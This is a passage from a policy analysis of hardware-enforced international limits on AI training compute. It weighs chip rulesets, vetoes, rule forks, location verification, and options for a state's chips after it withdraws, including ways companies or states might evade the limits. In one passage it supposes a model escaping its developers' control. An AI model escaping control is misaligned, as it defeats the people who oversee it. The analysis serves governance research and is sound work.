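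They call a baseline ruleset "technically very challenging" to implement in early versions of flexHEG and suggest that it might come later. The baseline must be permanent if states are to rely on it, so its designers could not fix a security flaw without the chip owners' cooperation. The list of approved workloads has a similar weakness, because people may discover what a model can do long after someone has irrevocably approved it. The treaty would also have to specify who may add to the list. If each state could approve workloads for itself, C could approve its own forbidden training run.

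The baseline is also hard to set. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline would weaken the agreement, while a very strict one would be little better than a shutdown. Slowing each chip down would not be enough alone. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A million H100s slowed this much would still have the combined speed of 10,000, enough to break the new limit if C could make so many slow chips work together.

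A baseline therefore has to limit how many chips can work on the same task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of firmware that blocks any training spread over more than 16 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 16 H100s about 50 years.

But developers are learning to train models across clusters with slow connections between them, which makes bandwidth limits less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without restricting other large-scale computing.

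### Rules that can only loosen

Another way to protect states from future rules is to limit what a new ruleset may contain. Aarne and Petrie call this technically challenging in general, because a principle such as "no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state" is hard to translate into something a chip can check. They consider a ratchet, which only allows rules to become more permissive, more feasible. The check is easy for a single number. The chip would accept an increase from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and reject a cut to 10²⁵.

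Optional updates have much the same effect. If rulesets never expire, an owner will install a new one only if it permits something useful that the old one did not. No approver can then stop the chips by refusing to sign, and owners need not worry that a later update will force them to report their activities. Optional updates also work well in an agreement that only verifies conduct, because each attestation includes the version the chip is running.

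Neither arrangement would help A and B. Under a strict ratchet, chips would reject the cut to 10²⁵ even if C agreed to it. Under optional updates, owners who wanted the higher limit would keep it. If A and B made the stricter version compulsory at home, the agreement would have two national versions of its rules. Owners could also decline a patch that closed a loophole, and a fixed limit would become less protective as algorithms improved.

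A ratchet makes more sense if the starting rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious incident that convinces governments advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The first ruleset could then forbid everything above a moderate FLOP threshold, and later ones could add exceptions for work that had proved safe. The first sealed chips might go only to data centres that run approved models, and research might move onto them later, after a general pause.

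In that situation, a deadlock would leave the strict rules in place, so the states that wanted more freedom would have to persuade the others. Some tightening would still be possible indirectly. Chips used for research could be set to send advanced models only to chips that had installed a later version with controls on running those models.

### Accepting the veto for research chips

All these arrangements are meant to prevent one state from stopping everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie also consider the view that this power is desirable, because AI development could endanger all of humanity and should therefore need the consent of every major party. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly presents expiring licences as a controllable pause button for governments or an international body. That pause follows a decision by the authority in charge of licences, whereas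 under a veto without extensions any approver could cause one by doing nothing.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one authority holding such leverage over them. Requiring several states' signatures prevents any single state from authorising a forbidden run, but it increases the number of states that can cause a shutdown. Governments would find this arrangement very hard to accept if it put hospitals, banks and power grids at risk.

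Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying the veto only to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished models would operate under a baseline ruleset that prevents their use for research. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which most of these chips operate under the baseline all the time, and owners apply for an operating licence only when they want to develop models. If Ruleset 1 lapsed on 1 April, existing AI services would continue in all three countries, but large training runs would stop until A, B and C agreed.

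This would change who benefits from a deadlock. With extensions, C gets the 10²⁶ limit it wants for as long as the parties disagree. A veto over research chips would instead prevent anyone from training a frontier model until they agree, which favors whichever state minds a pause least. That could be a cautious state, or one that is behind in AI and glad to see the leaders stop. Drafters who believe continued development is the greater danger may prefer this outcome, but a leading AI state has an obvious reason to reject it.

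The arrangement also depends on the baseline ruleset, which has its own technical difficulties, and on keeping research separate from deployment. Software can help distinguish the two. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

Even honest deployment can help make AI more capable. Developers can train a new model on an older model's answers (distillation), and can improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation per task. A treaty that exempted deployment chips from the veto would therefore need to limit how much computation each approved model could use and where its outputs could go. Otherwise, AI capabilities could keep advancing during the pause.

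## Running two versions of the rules at once

When every chip must follow the same ruleset, if one state rejects a change, either everybody stays under the old limit or everybody's research stops. A rule fork avoids both by letting chips in different jurisdictions enforce different versions of the rules. This would match the default in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, under which an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

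Suppose states A, B and C now have a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A and C want to lower it to 10²⁴, but this time B refuses. Under a fork, chips in A and C would stop a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, and chips in B would stop it at 10²⁵.

The basic flexHEG configuration doesn't allow two versions at once, because no chip installs a ruleset that B has not signed. To allow them, the drafters would have to let each ruleset name the states it applies to, and let chips in A and C accept a ruleset signed only by A and C. That exception should cover only stricter rules. If A and C could also raise their own limits without B, B would lose the protection it joined for. A chip can easily check whether a change to a single number makes a rule stricter. A ruleset that tightened one rule and loosened another would need all three signatures.

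B also needs a safeguard, because its version of the rules would expire every few months like any other. If extending it required A's or C's signature, they could end B's exception by not signing. The treaty could let B extend its own version alone as long as B admits inspectors and its chips attest. Signing devices that prevent double signing would then have to allow one current ruleset per jurisdiction instead of one for the whole system.

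### National rules in Wi-Fi equipment

Wi-Fi equipment has worked in a similar way for years. In the 2.4 GHz band, most of Europe allows channels 1 to 13, while devices sold in the United States normally use only 1 to 11. The Linux operating system, which runs many routers, reads each country's permitted channels and power levels from a database after checking that the database carries its maintainers' digital signature. A device with no country set starts with restrictive rules acceptable almost everywhere. It can then take a country code from its owner or from a nearby access point. If the two codes conflict, Linux can limit the device to what both countries allow.

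An AI ruleset could take the same form. One signed file would set a limit of 10²⁴ for A and C and 10²⁵ for B, and chips everywhere would read it with the same firmware. The stricter limit would be the default.

The country code is the weak point in Wi-Fi. In 2016 the router maker TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a case with the US Federal Communications Commission because some of its routers let American owners select another country's code and transmit above the US power limit. Under the commission's later, stricter rules for the 6 GHz band, a standard-power access point must determine its own location and fetch a list of permitted frequencies every day, and it must stop transmitting if it cannot get one by the end of the following day.

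However, less is at stake with Wi-Fi than with AI chips. Wi-Fi signals fade within a few hundred metres at most, so a looser rule in B hardly affects A. But a company can copy an AI model from B to A in hours, and it would gain far more from a false country code than the owner of a home router does.

### What ties a chip to a version

The simplest method is to give each chip the version of the rules used by the state where its registered owner is based. This would stop A's companies from escaping the lower limit by building data centres in B. But they could still rent chips from an owner based in B, and a company from B could run the looser version inside A. Owners can also hide who they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that buyers trying to evade US export controls often use shell companies.

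With licences, a government instead decides which version of the rules a chip follows. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that each need their own signed operating licence from the government of the place where the owner intends to use them. The licence could also name the ruleset. But a licence proves only that a government issued it, not where the chip is, so B could sell licences for chips that were really in A. Moving a chip from one state's list to the other's should therefore require both governments' signatures.

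The remaining method is to check where the chip physically is. GPS will not do, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with its identity key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, *c*. If the reply comes back after ρ seconds, the chip can be no further away than

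r = ½ × ρ × ⅔*c*,

which is about 100 km for each millisecond.

The precision of this method depends on the landmarks. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, first timed signals between a rented GPU in Sofia and 30 public landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method could not rule out Reykjavik. They then used 168 probes around the world to place an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its declared data centre. They placed an older V100, which had fewer landmarks nearby, within 270 km. Each of these later tests rejected all eleven false locations, but those locations were scattered across the globe, so the tests do not show that the method can tell neighbouring countries apart. Some data centres in southern Malaysia are less than 44 km from Singapore. Nvidia's own software is meant only to match the accuracy of other internet-based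 location services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

A landmark beside each of B's large data centres would make the location measurement much more precise. Petrie and colleagues point out that the landmark could be a flexHEG device. The chip could also take the measurement itself and prove that it was in an allowed area without revealing its exact location.

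Alpay and Alpay stress that a chip's owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show where it is. This works well for a fork if chips apply the stricter version, 10²⁴, by default and switch only when a quick exchange with a landmark inside B shows that they are there. An owner would then gain nothing by delaying the signal.

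An owner who extracted a chip's identity key could still cheat by having a machine in B answer for a chip in A. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of stored keys. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. Avellar and Grunewald add that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify the timings. B would have a motive to do so if the looser limit brought it business, so A and C would want to help run the landmarks. B might resent foreign servers that decide what its chips may do. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after US legislators proposed location tracking.

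Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But nobody is yet required to build such a network. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March text let the US Commerce Department choose periodic on-site audits instead of location signals.

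The methods would probably work best together. A licence would name the version, a location check would confirm it, and a registry would show who was responsible. If they conflicted, the chip would apply the stricter limit. This is milder than remotely locking down chips in restricted locations, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests regulators could eventually do.

### When an owner sells or moves a chip

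Suppose a company in A sells 5,000 chips to a buyer in B. Nobody can check the chips' location in transit, because the timing method works only on chips that are installed and connected. This hardly matters for choosing which version of the rules to apply, since chips can't train anything while they are being shipped. When the buyer switches them on, they should apply the 10²⁴ version until they have both a licence from B and a quick exchange with a landmark there.

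Whether the chips should then move to 10²⁵ is a political choice. If they do, anyone in A who wants looser chips can ship them across the border. Rollback protection would also have to treat the two versions as separate series, or the chips would reject B's older ruleset. If the chips stay at 10²⁴, this loophole closes. But if A and C make most of the world's chips, B's exception would gradually disappear as its existing stock aged. This would take roughly three to four years, based on an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Petrie and Aarne, of how long older chips stay useful for frontier work. B would probably see this as a slow way of forcing the amendment on it, so the treaty should settle the matter before any state rejects an amendment.

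Movement from B to A is more urgent to detect. If a company secretly moved 10,000 H100s to A and the chips kept running B's looser version, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A monthly location check would be far too slow. Chips running the looser version would need a check every day, and larger clusters would need one every few hours.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US export rules, a manufacturer is not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless the manufacturer knew of the plan, although foreign resellers are liable themselves. A treaty could instead hold the registered owner responsible until both governments had recorded the transfer. To test the registry, inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy.

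Inspectors should switch a chip on and have it attest to its identity and its ruleset, because checking the label would not be enough. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped.

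### Separating patches from rule changes

A state's right to refuse a rule change should not let it refuse security patches. If B's chips miss a patch, someone may remove every limit on them, including the one B accepted. A fork could build on Petrie and Aarne's distinction between updating the whole system and changing a parameter. All chips would run the same firmware but read their limit from a separate file. The firmware would expire after a short time, so everyone would have to install patches, but B could renew the file containing its own limit.

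The distinction is less clear when a repair changes what the chips permit. Suppose an engineer discovers that the firmware misses half the operations in a new number format. A developer in B has planned a run that the faulty firmware counts as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After the repair, the same run counts as 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and B's chips block it. A and C would call this a patch because it restores the limit that everyone agreed to. B could reply that its developers bought hardware based on the old count, and that for them the repair cut the limit in half.

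The parties could settle most such disputes with a test. They would keep a shared set of sample workloads, some allowed and some forbidden, and run it under both the old and new firmware. If every result stayed the same, the update would count as a patch. If a result changed, a technical panel would decide whether the new result correctly applied the written rule. The panel might also temporarily allow runs already under way to continue. Each state should compile the published source code itself and confirm that the output exactly matches the file it is being asked to sign, so that nobody can hide a new rule in a patch.

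Patches should reach B on the same day as everyone else. An attacker can often identify the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old code with the new, so any chip still running the old firmware becomes easier to break.

### The Ethereum split of 2016

Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money and programs, split in 2016 into two branches that follow different versions of its rules. In June of that year, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. In July, most participants installed new software that moved the ether so that investors could reclaim it. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger and kept the old rules. Their branch became Ethereum Classic, and both branches still exist.

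At first, both branches accepted the same signatures. When someone sent coins on one branch, a stranger could copy the signed instruction to the other and move the matching coins there too. Developers later fixed this by adding a branch number to what users sign. Forked AI chips would need the same precaution from the start. A receipt showing that a run kept within the limit should name the limit, or a company could present a receipt from B as proof of compliance in A.

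Ethereum Classic also became easier to attack, because far fewer computers protected it. In 2019 and again in 2020, attackers gained a majority of its computing power for long enough to rewrite parts of its ledger. B would face a similar danger if only its own engineers maintained the old version, which is a good reason to keep the firmware common.

The comparison with Ethereum fails in two ways. Anyone could join either Ethereum branch without permission, whereas a chip's owner would not be able to choose which version it runs. The branches also kept separate ledgers after the split, so a coin on one was not valid on the other, but a model can be moved from B to A and work just as well there.

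### A training run across the border

A company from A wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about two weeks, but in A the chips would stop the run a fifth of the way through. The company rents a data centre in B, where the run is well within the limit, and brings the finished model back to A. The model might be a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

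No chip has broken its rules, but A may have broken its promise to C, depending on the treaty's wording. A duty to prevent large runs on A's territory, for example, would not cover A's companies abroad.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, exported data can carry a certificate similar to the receipts that chips exchange. Chips in A could read from it that training the model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would block further training because the total is already above the 10²⁴ limit, but a limit on training would not stop the company from using the model.

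The company could also delete the certificate. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to handle unlabelled data: an auditor can vouch for its origin, or the chips can accept it only after a long delay. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer who kept restarting from unlabelled copies would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The delay is much less effective when a model moves between areas with different limits, because the company has to wait only once. Three months after the run in B, the model could enter A with a count of zero, and the company could train it for up to another 10²⁴ FLOP.

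Splitting the training run between A and B is easier still. If chips in A do slightly less than the first fifth, the log shows just under 10²⁴ FLOP when the partly trained model is moved to B, where chips can finish the training. The reverse order fails, because chips in A would block further training on a model whose log already showed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips in A could even supply most of the computation for a model that A had banned. The company could run several separate workloads there, each just under 10²⁴ FLOP, to train parts of the model or generate training data. Chips in B would then combine the results, and the total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be within B's limit. This would probably be less efficient than one continuous run.

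One response is to apply the stricter version to joint runs. Each receipt would carry the lowest limit of any chip that contributed, and every later chip would apply that limit to the total. The split run would then stop in B at 10²⁴ FLOP. B's chips would need code that enforces a limit B rejected, but B might agree because the code would not affect runs carried out entirely in B. It would want the lower limit to apply only if the other states' chips had done a minimum share of the operations, perhaps 1 per cent. Otherwise, a dataset cleaned on a single chip in A could bring a whole run in B under that limit.

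A and C could also set an import condition, under which their chips would run a large model only if a certificate showed that its training had met the new limit. A and C would have to exempt models trained lawfully before the change. Dated certificates would identify most of these, and a fixed list could cover models older than the chips.

The condition would have to define "large", which is hard to do well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would therefore also take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip cannot determine from a model's size how much computation went into it, so the condition would have to cover quite small models. B's developers would lose customers in two countries, and B would complain that A and C were punishing it for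 using a right the treaty gave it.

The third response is to tolerate the difference. No member could use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and A and C could see from the certificates how many runs in B fell between the two limits. This is reasonable if B has little computing power to rent out or expects to accept the amendment within about a year.

| What the company does | Stricter version for joint runs | Import condition | Toleration |
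|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model entirely in B and brings it to A | The model is usable in A. | Chips in A refuse to run it. | The model is usable in A. |
| Starts the run in A, finishes it in B and brings the model to A | Chips in B stop the run at 10²⁴ FLOP. | The run finishes, but chips in A refuse to run the model. | The model is usable in A. |
| Trains the model in B and lets customers in A use it over the internet | The service is available. | The service is available unless A also restricts foreign services. | The service is available. |

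The choice depends on what A and C fear. If they worry about what people at home could do with a more capable model, an import condition would help, though it would also need restrictions on remote services. If they worry that such a model could escape its developers' control, or that someone could steal and spread it, it makes little difference which country's chips trained it. A fork does not remove either danger, so they would still have to persuade B.

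### Whether to allow forks

The main argument for a fork is that it keeps B in the agreement. B's chips still stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, and B still admits inspectors to its data centres and installs security patches. If A and C insisted on a single version, B might leave and eventually escape every limit. A fork also lets A and C adopt the lower limit at once instead of waiting for B. States that rejected the 2024 amendments to the Health Regulations remained in the Regulations, apart from any that left for other reasons.

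This assumes that B would otherwise have left. If it was bluffing, A and C have given up their main means of persuading it. They can't know in advance whether B is bluffing, but they can make a fork less attractive to B than accepting the amendment and more attractive than leaving. An import condition does this, as does a rule that keeps newly delivered chips on the stricter version.

Critics of forks can point out that training will move to B, as it does in the example. The income would also give B a reason to keep refusing. The amount of training that moves depends on how many chips B has. A company can rent spare capacity within days, but new data centres need power, buildings and chips, and A and C may control the supply of chips. A and C would see the shift from certificates while it was still small. They would be in a weaker position if B already had a large stock of chips or made its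 own.

The other objection is that each fork makes the next refusal easier. If B keeps its higher limit and gains business from it, C has less reason to accept the next cut. The versions could also multiply. If states could refuse each of ten rules separately, there would be 1,024 possible versions, and engineers would have to check every patch against each one in use.

Drafters could address this by allowing no more than two versions at a time and giving the older one an end date, perhaps two years away. By then B would have to accept the new limit, persuade the others to extend the exception, or leave. This would suit a government that needs time to get an amendment through its parliament. Most of the governments that rejected the changes to the Health Regulations were in that position. If the disagreement lasts, the end date only postpones B's choice between giving in and leaving.

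## Choosing what chips do after a state withdraws

Suppose C rejects the cut to 10²⁵ FLOP, gives notice and leaves. When its withdrawal takes effect, C has a million sealed chips that enforce the old limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and A and B have two million between them. If C could run all its chips on one job at 40 per cent of full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three days and 10²⁷ in about a month.

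Whatever the drafters choose for C's chips, they should end C's role as an approver for other states' chips on the day its membership ends. Otherwise, C could leave the agreement and still veto the lower limit in A and B.

### Freezing the last accepted rules

A freeze comes closest to what Aarne and Petrie have in mind. C's chips keep the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and C can get around it only as fast as it can make or obtain chips without guarantee processors. At 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, C would need ten months to collect 100,000 and nearly ten more to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on them. Aarne and Petrie add that members could spread out the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone.

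However, a freeze isn't automatic, because the ruleset expires after three months. If a majority of approvers can extend it, A and B will decide every three months whether C's chips keep working, and could shut them down by not extending it. A freeze therefore needs either an exit ruleset with no expiry date or one that C can extend alone. A and B should keep offering security patches, because a flaw could free C's chips from the rules, but C would have little reason to install them.

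Hospitals, banks and most companies in C would notice no change. C's AI developers could still do a lot of training, because the limit applies to each training run, not to the total. C could finish a run just under 10²⁶ FLOP every three days, with no inspectors in its data centres. A fork would have given C the same limit but kept the inspections. If a freeze were the only consequence of withdrawal, C might do better by leaving than by staying as a dissenting member.

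C therefore has to lose something else, most obviously its supply of new chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states that commit to safe practices and pass checks may accumulate large numbers of the most advanced chips. This works as long as the suppliers all keep refusing to sell to C. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls seem difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break them. If B resumed sales to C, the main penalty for leaving would disappear.

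### Reverting to earlier or stricter rules

One way to revert is to return C's chips to an earlier ruleset, such as the one in force when C joined, which would cancel every later amendment. C would gain if those amendments had tightened the rules and lose if they had loosened them. The chips should apply the old limits through current firmware, as in a fork.

The other possibility is that C's chips follow the baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. C's hospitals could keep running approved models, but large training runs and any other unapproved large-scale work would stop. C's chips would pose little immediate threat to A and B as long as their seals held.

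But C would know when its chips were going to revert, so it would have a strong reason to work on breaking the seals while it was still a member, and to keep older chips that have none. A freeze creates less urgency, because nothing on C's chips changes when C leaves.

The list of approved models can also cause problems. If the list closes on the day C leaves, C's hospitals will be using the same models five years later. If A and B control additions, they can charge C for new models or refuse them during an unrelated dispute. One solution is to let a neutral panel approve models for use in C but not approve training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar conversion, in which firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences would make existing chips useful only for running finished models.

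A and B could also abuse a harsh setting by provoking C to withdraw. They could propose a rule that C was bound to find unacceptable, and once C left, the baseline would shut down its AI developers. Drafters who choose the baseline should therefore let a state that rejects an amendment stay in the agreement under the old limit, at least for a time.

### Unlocking the leaver's chips

If the chips unlock, C keeps full use of them and nobody who depends on them suffers an interruption. But this puts A and B at risk, because C could start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the first day and finish it within a month, possibly before they had agreed on a response.

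States would be in much the same position under an agreement that the hardware did not enforce. Finke assumes that no signatory can halt another's AI development, although he hopes that the means to do so will exist. On this assumption, a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation. Finke recommends a right to withdraw largely because a state outside the agreement might catch up with its members, and he would omit that right if there were no such state.

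Unlocking is easiest to abuse when membership gives access to chips. C could join, spend three years buying chips that no supplier would have sold to a non-member, and then leave with a million unrestricted chips.

A staged unlock would reduce this danger. The limit on C's chips might stay at 10²⁶ FLOP for the first year, rise to 10²⁷ for the second and disappear after the third. A and B would have time to negotiate or prepare, and C would know when the limit would end. C would therefore have less reason to spend heavily on breaking the seals than it would under a permanent freeze.

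### Locking the chips down

A lock-down leaves C with hardware that doesn't work. The usual method is to stop renewing the chips' licences. Petrie proposes making this harder to defeat by embedding thousands of "security blocks" in each chip. Ansari explains that each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and counts down a usage allowance. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the block halts that circuitry. Even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add only 400 million transistors to a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. Ansari says this kind of off-switch still needs research and development.

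A lock-down can also be permanent. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it. Capacitors could send an excessive voltage through critical parts, or a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could melt them. Capacitors would suit existing chips because they need no change to the main chip, whereas nanothermite is more experimental. Such methods make sense against someone cutting a chip open, but after a lawful withdrawal they would destroy equipment that C might bring back into the agreement a year later, and nobody could correct a mistake.

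This setting would hurt hospitals and firms most, including firms in A and B that buy services from data centres in C. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computing work instead of a period of time. These could partly solve the problem, because a hospital could receive a final licence large enough for a year of normal use. The licence would have to name the permitted workloads. Otherwise, C could pool the hospitals' allowances for a training run.

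A and B might be less safe the next day than they would be in theory, because C would have lost most of its AI computing at once and might treat this as an attack. The off-switch would also affect C's behaviour for years beforehand, leading it to put off replacing its older chips and to keep sealed ones out of anything it could not do without.

Whoever can lock chips down after a state withdraws may also be able to do it during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. But after leaving, C can license its own chips if it is one of those states, and otherwise needs only one of them to agree to license its chips. This protection against abuse also makes a lock-down less likely to work when A and B want it.

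Scher and colleagues mention a more direct version in the notes to the MIRI draft treaty. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches inside each other's large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's without waiting for a withdrawal. Each country would hold back mainly because the other could reply in kind, but this restraint would fail if one secretly disabled the switches on its own soil. Fear of this could tempt the other to act first in a crisis.

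A chip's owner can block an order to stop, so a reliable kill switch would have to be a licence that each country kept renewing for the other. The same notes describe a similar second option, in which new chips need continuing approval from several parties, who could withhold it from a state that left.

### Taking the chips away

The MIRI draft relies on physical removal. Article XV lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. During the notice period, the state must help certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable.

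C would keep very little. The draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so hospitals could presumably keep clusters up to that size, but larger users would have to rent computing abroad. A million H100s would have cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, and Article XV does not mention compensation.

Moving the chips would be a large but manageable job. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so C would have to ship 125,000 servers weighing about 16,000 tonnes, or about 340 servers a day over the draft's 12-month notice period. Inspectors could count the servers, which is an advantage over any setting that depends on firmware. A chip that has left the country also poses no further risk there, even if its seal is weak.

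If A and B took over C's million chips after C withdrew, their own stock would grow by half, which would give them a motive to drive C out. The chips should therefore go into monitored storage or be made unusable by anyone. It is unclear what would happen if the United States or China left. The Council works by consensus, and Article XV has no separate rule for a Council member that is leaving, so that member might be able to block every proposed destination for its chips. An earlier version of Article XV put a single international agency in charge of removing the chips.

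Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties. They think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal but admit that "in practice, this is challenging". Their example is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A state determined to build a forbidden AI system could similarly announce its withdrawal and keep its chips.

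Under the draft, a state that has left remains subject to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is trying to develop superintelligence. These can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters and, as a last resort, military strikes. Parties must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical. A small state might comply with a removal clause backed by force, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China shipping out its data centres because the other threatened to bomb them.

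Scher and colleagues also suggest placing key AI infrastructure in third countries from the start. If C's largest clusters were in a neutral country, N, then N could confiscate or destroy them after C left, without C's cooperation. C's hospitals could keep smaller clusters at home. But N would gain a great deal of power over C and come under pressure from every side in a crisis. C would also have to trust N with its companies' models and data. The idea seems better suited to clusters used for frontier research than to those that run public services.

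### Releasing one state or all of them

So far only the rules on C's chips have changed. The effect of any setting also depends on what A and B are allowed to do with their chips, because the danger comes largely from the difference between what they and C are allowed to do.

Suppose C's chips unlock immediately, while A and B need 60 days to agree on a looser ruleset, test it and install it. By then C could have completed two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, each ten times larger than anything A and B could run. Finke puts the current gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months, so a two-month head start would be substantial.

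A one-sided release can also favour the states that remain. If C's chips are frozen and C is no longer an approver, A and B can sign a looser ruleset for themselves. Their two million chips could then complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the limit still in force on C's chips, in about five months. Neither side would have treaty obligations to the other, but only C's chips would still be held to the old limit.

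The drafters could prevent this with a parity rule. C's frozen chips would accept any looser limit that A and B had signed for their own chips, so that A and B could not raise the limit only for themselves. The chips would only have to check that the new limit was higher and the signatures were valid. A and B would have to publish every ruleset they signed, since they could otherwise loosen their own limit and withhold the file from C. The rule would cover only sealed chips, so a state with a large stock of older ones would still have an advantage.

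Another way to avoid a one-sided release is to free every state when one leaves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, did this. After a minimum term, any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

A general release denies C a head start, which removes one reason to leave. The resulting race would still be unequal, since A and B have twice as many chips. A general release also lets any member end the agreement for everyone. A state with only 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so its departure would hardly justify unlocking three million chips. A general release should therefore apply only if the departing state holds a significant share of the members' computing power, perhaps a tenth.

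Even then, A and B might prefer to keep their limit. A general release could allow them to loosen it without making the change automatic. They would probably loosen it if C had a large stock of unsealed chips, but could wait if C had none.

### Chips with ties to two countries

No published proposal seems to settle which exit setting applies when a chip is in one state and its owner is from another. Suppose a company from C owns 50,000 chips in A. If the setting followed ownership, an unlock would release them inside a country still enforcing the limit, and a lock-down would cut off the company's customers in A. These chips should stay under A's rules while they are in A.

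The company might then ship the chips home. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could detect that they had crossed a border without authorisation and disable their key functions. A milder rule would keep A's limit on the chips, wherever they went, until A recorded their transfer. A might also be tempted to seize the chips once C had left. Unless the treaty forbids seizure, companies from any state that might withdraw will be reluctant to build data centres abroad.

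Suppose a company from A owns 50,000 chips in C. An exit setting based only on location would unlock them along with the other chips there, even though their owner is still subject to A's laws. C might also confiscate them, and the owner could then no longer keep their use within A's limit. These chips should keep that limit, and the owner should have time to remove them. If the exit setting instead locks down chips in C, the foreign-owned ones need an exemption for approved work, or A will disable its own company's equipment.

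A workable rule is to apply a looser exit setting only to chips that are in the withdrawing state and that its companies or government owned on the day it gave notice. The fixed date stops the state from unlocking foreign-owned chips by buying them during the notice period.

Location checks become harder to trust after C withdraws, because C may control the landmarks on its territory. Petrie and colleagues point out that if a landmark can identify a chip, the landmark's operator can shut down that chip by refusing to answer it. They suggest anonymous signals and landmarks run by several states. Landmarks in neighbouring countries might have to replace those in C, which would make the checks less precise.

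Chips that C bought before joining raise a question of fairness. Many will have no guarantee processor, so no exit setting can affect them. Aarne and Petrie propose that members register these chips, but that would only let A and B know what C will have when it leaves.

If C had fitted some of these older chips with a guarantee processor on joining, it could reasonably ask for them back unrestricted. Refusing would encourage other states to hide their old chips instead of bringing them in, but agreeing would give C chips it could use right away for a forbidden run. That risk would be greatest at first and much smaller once the older chips had fallen behind. In the early years, the other members could offer to buy the old chips or exchange them for new sealed ones.

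### Leaving because another state cheated

Suppose A secretly removes the limits on its chips and completes a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and C finds out and withdraws. A freeze would limit C to runs a fifth the size of A's, and a lock-down would punish C although A broke the agreement. Article XV of the MIRI draft makes no exception for this case, so C would have to give up its large clusters whatever its reason for leaving.

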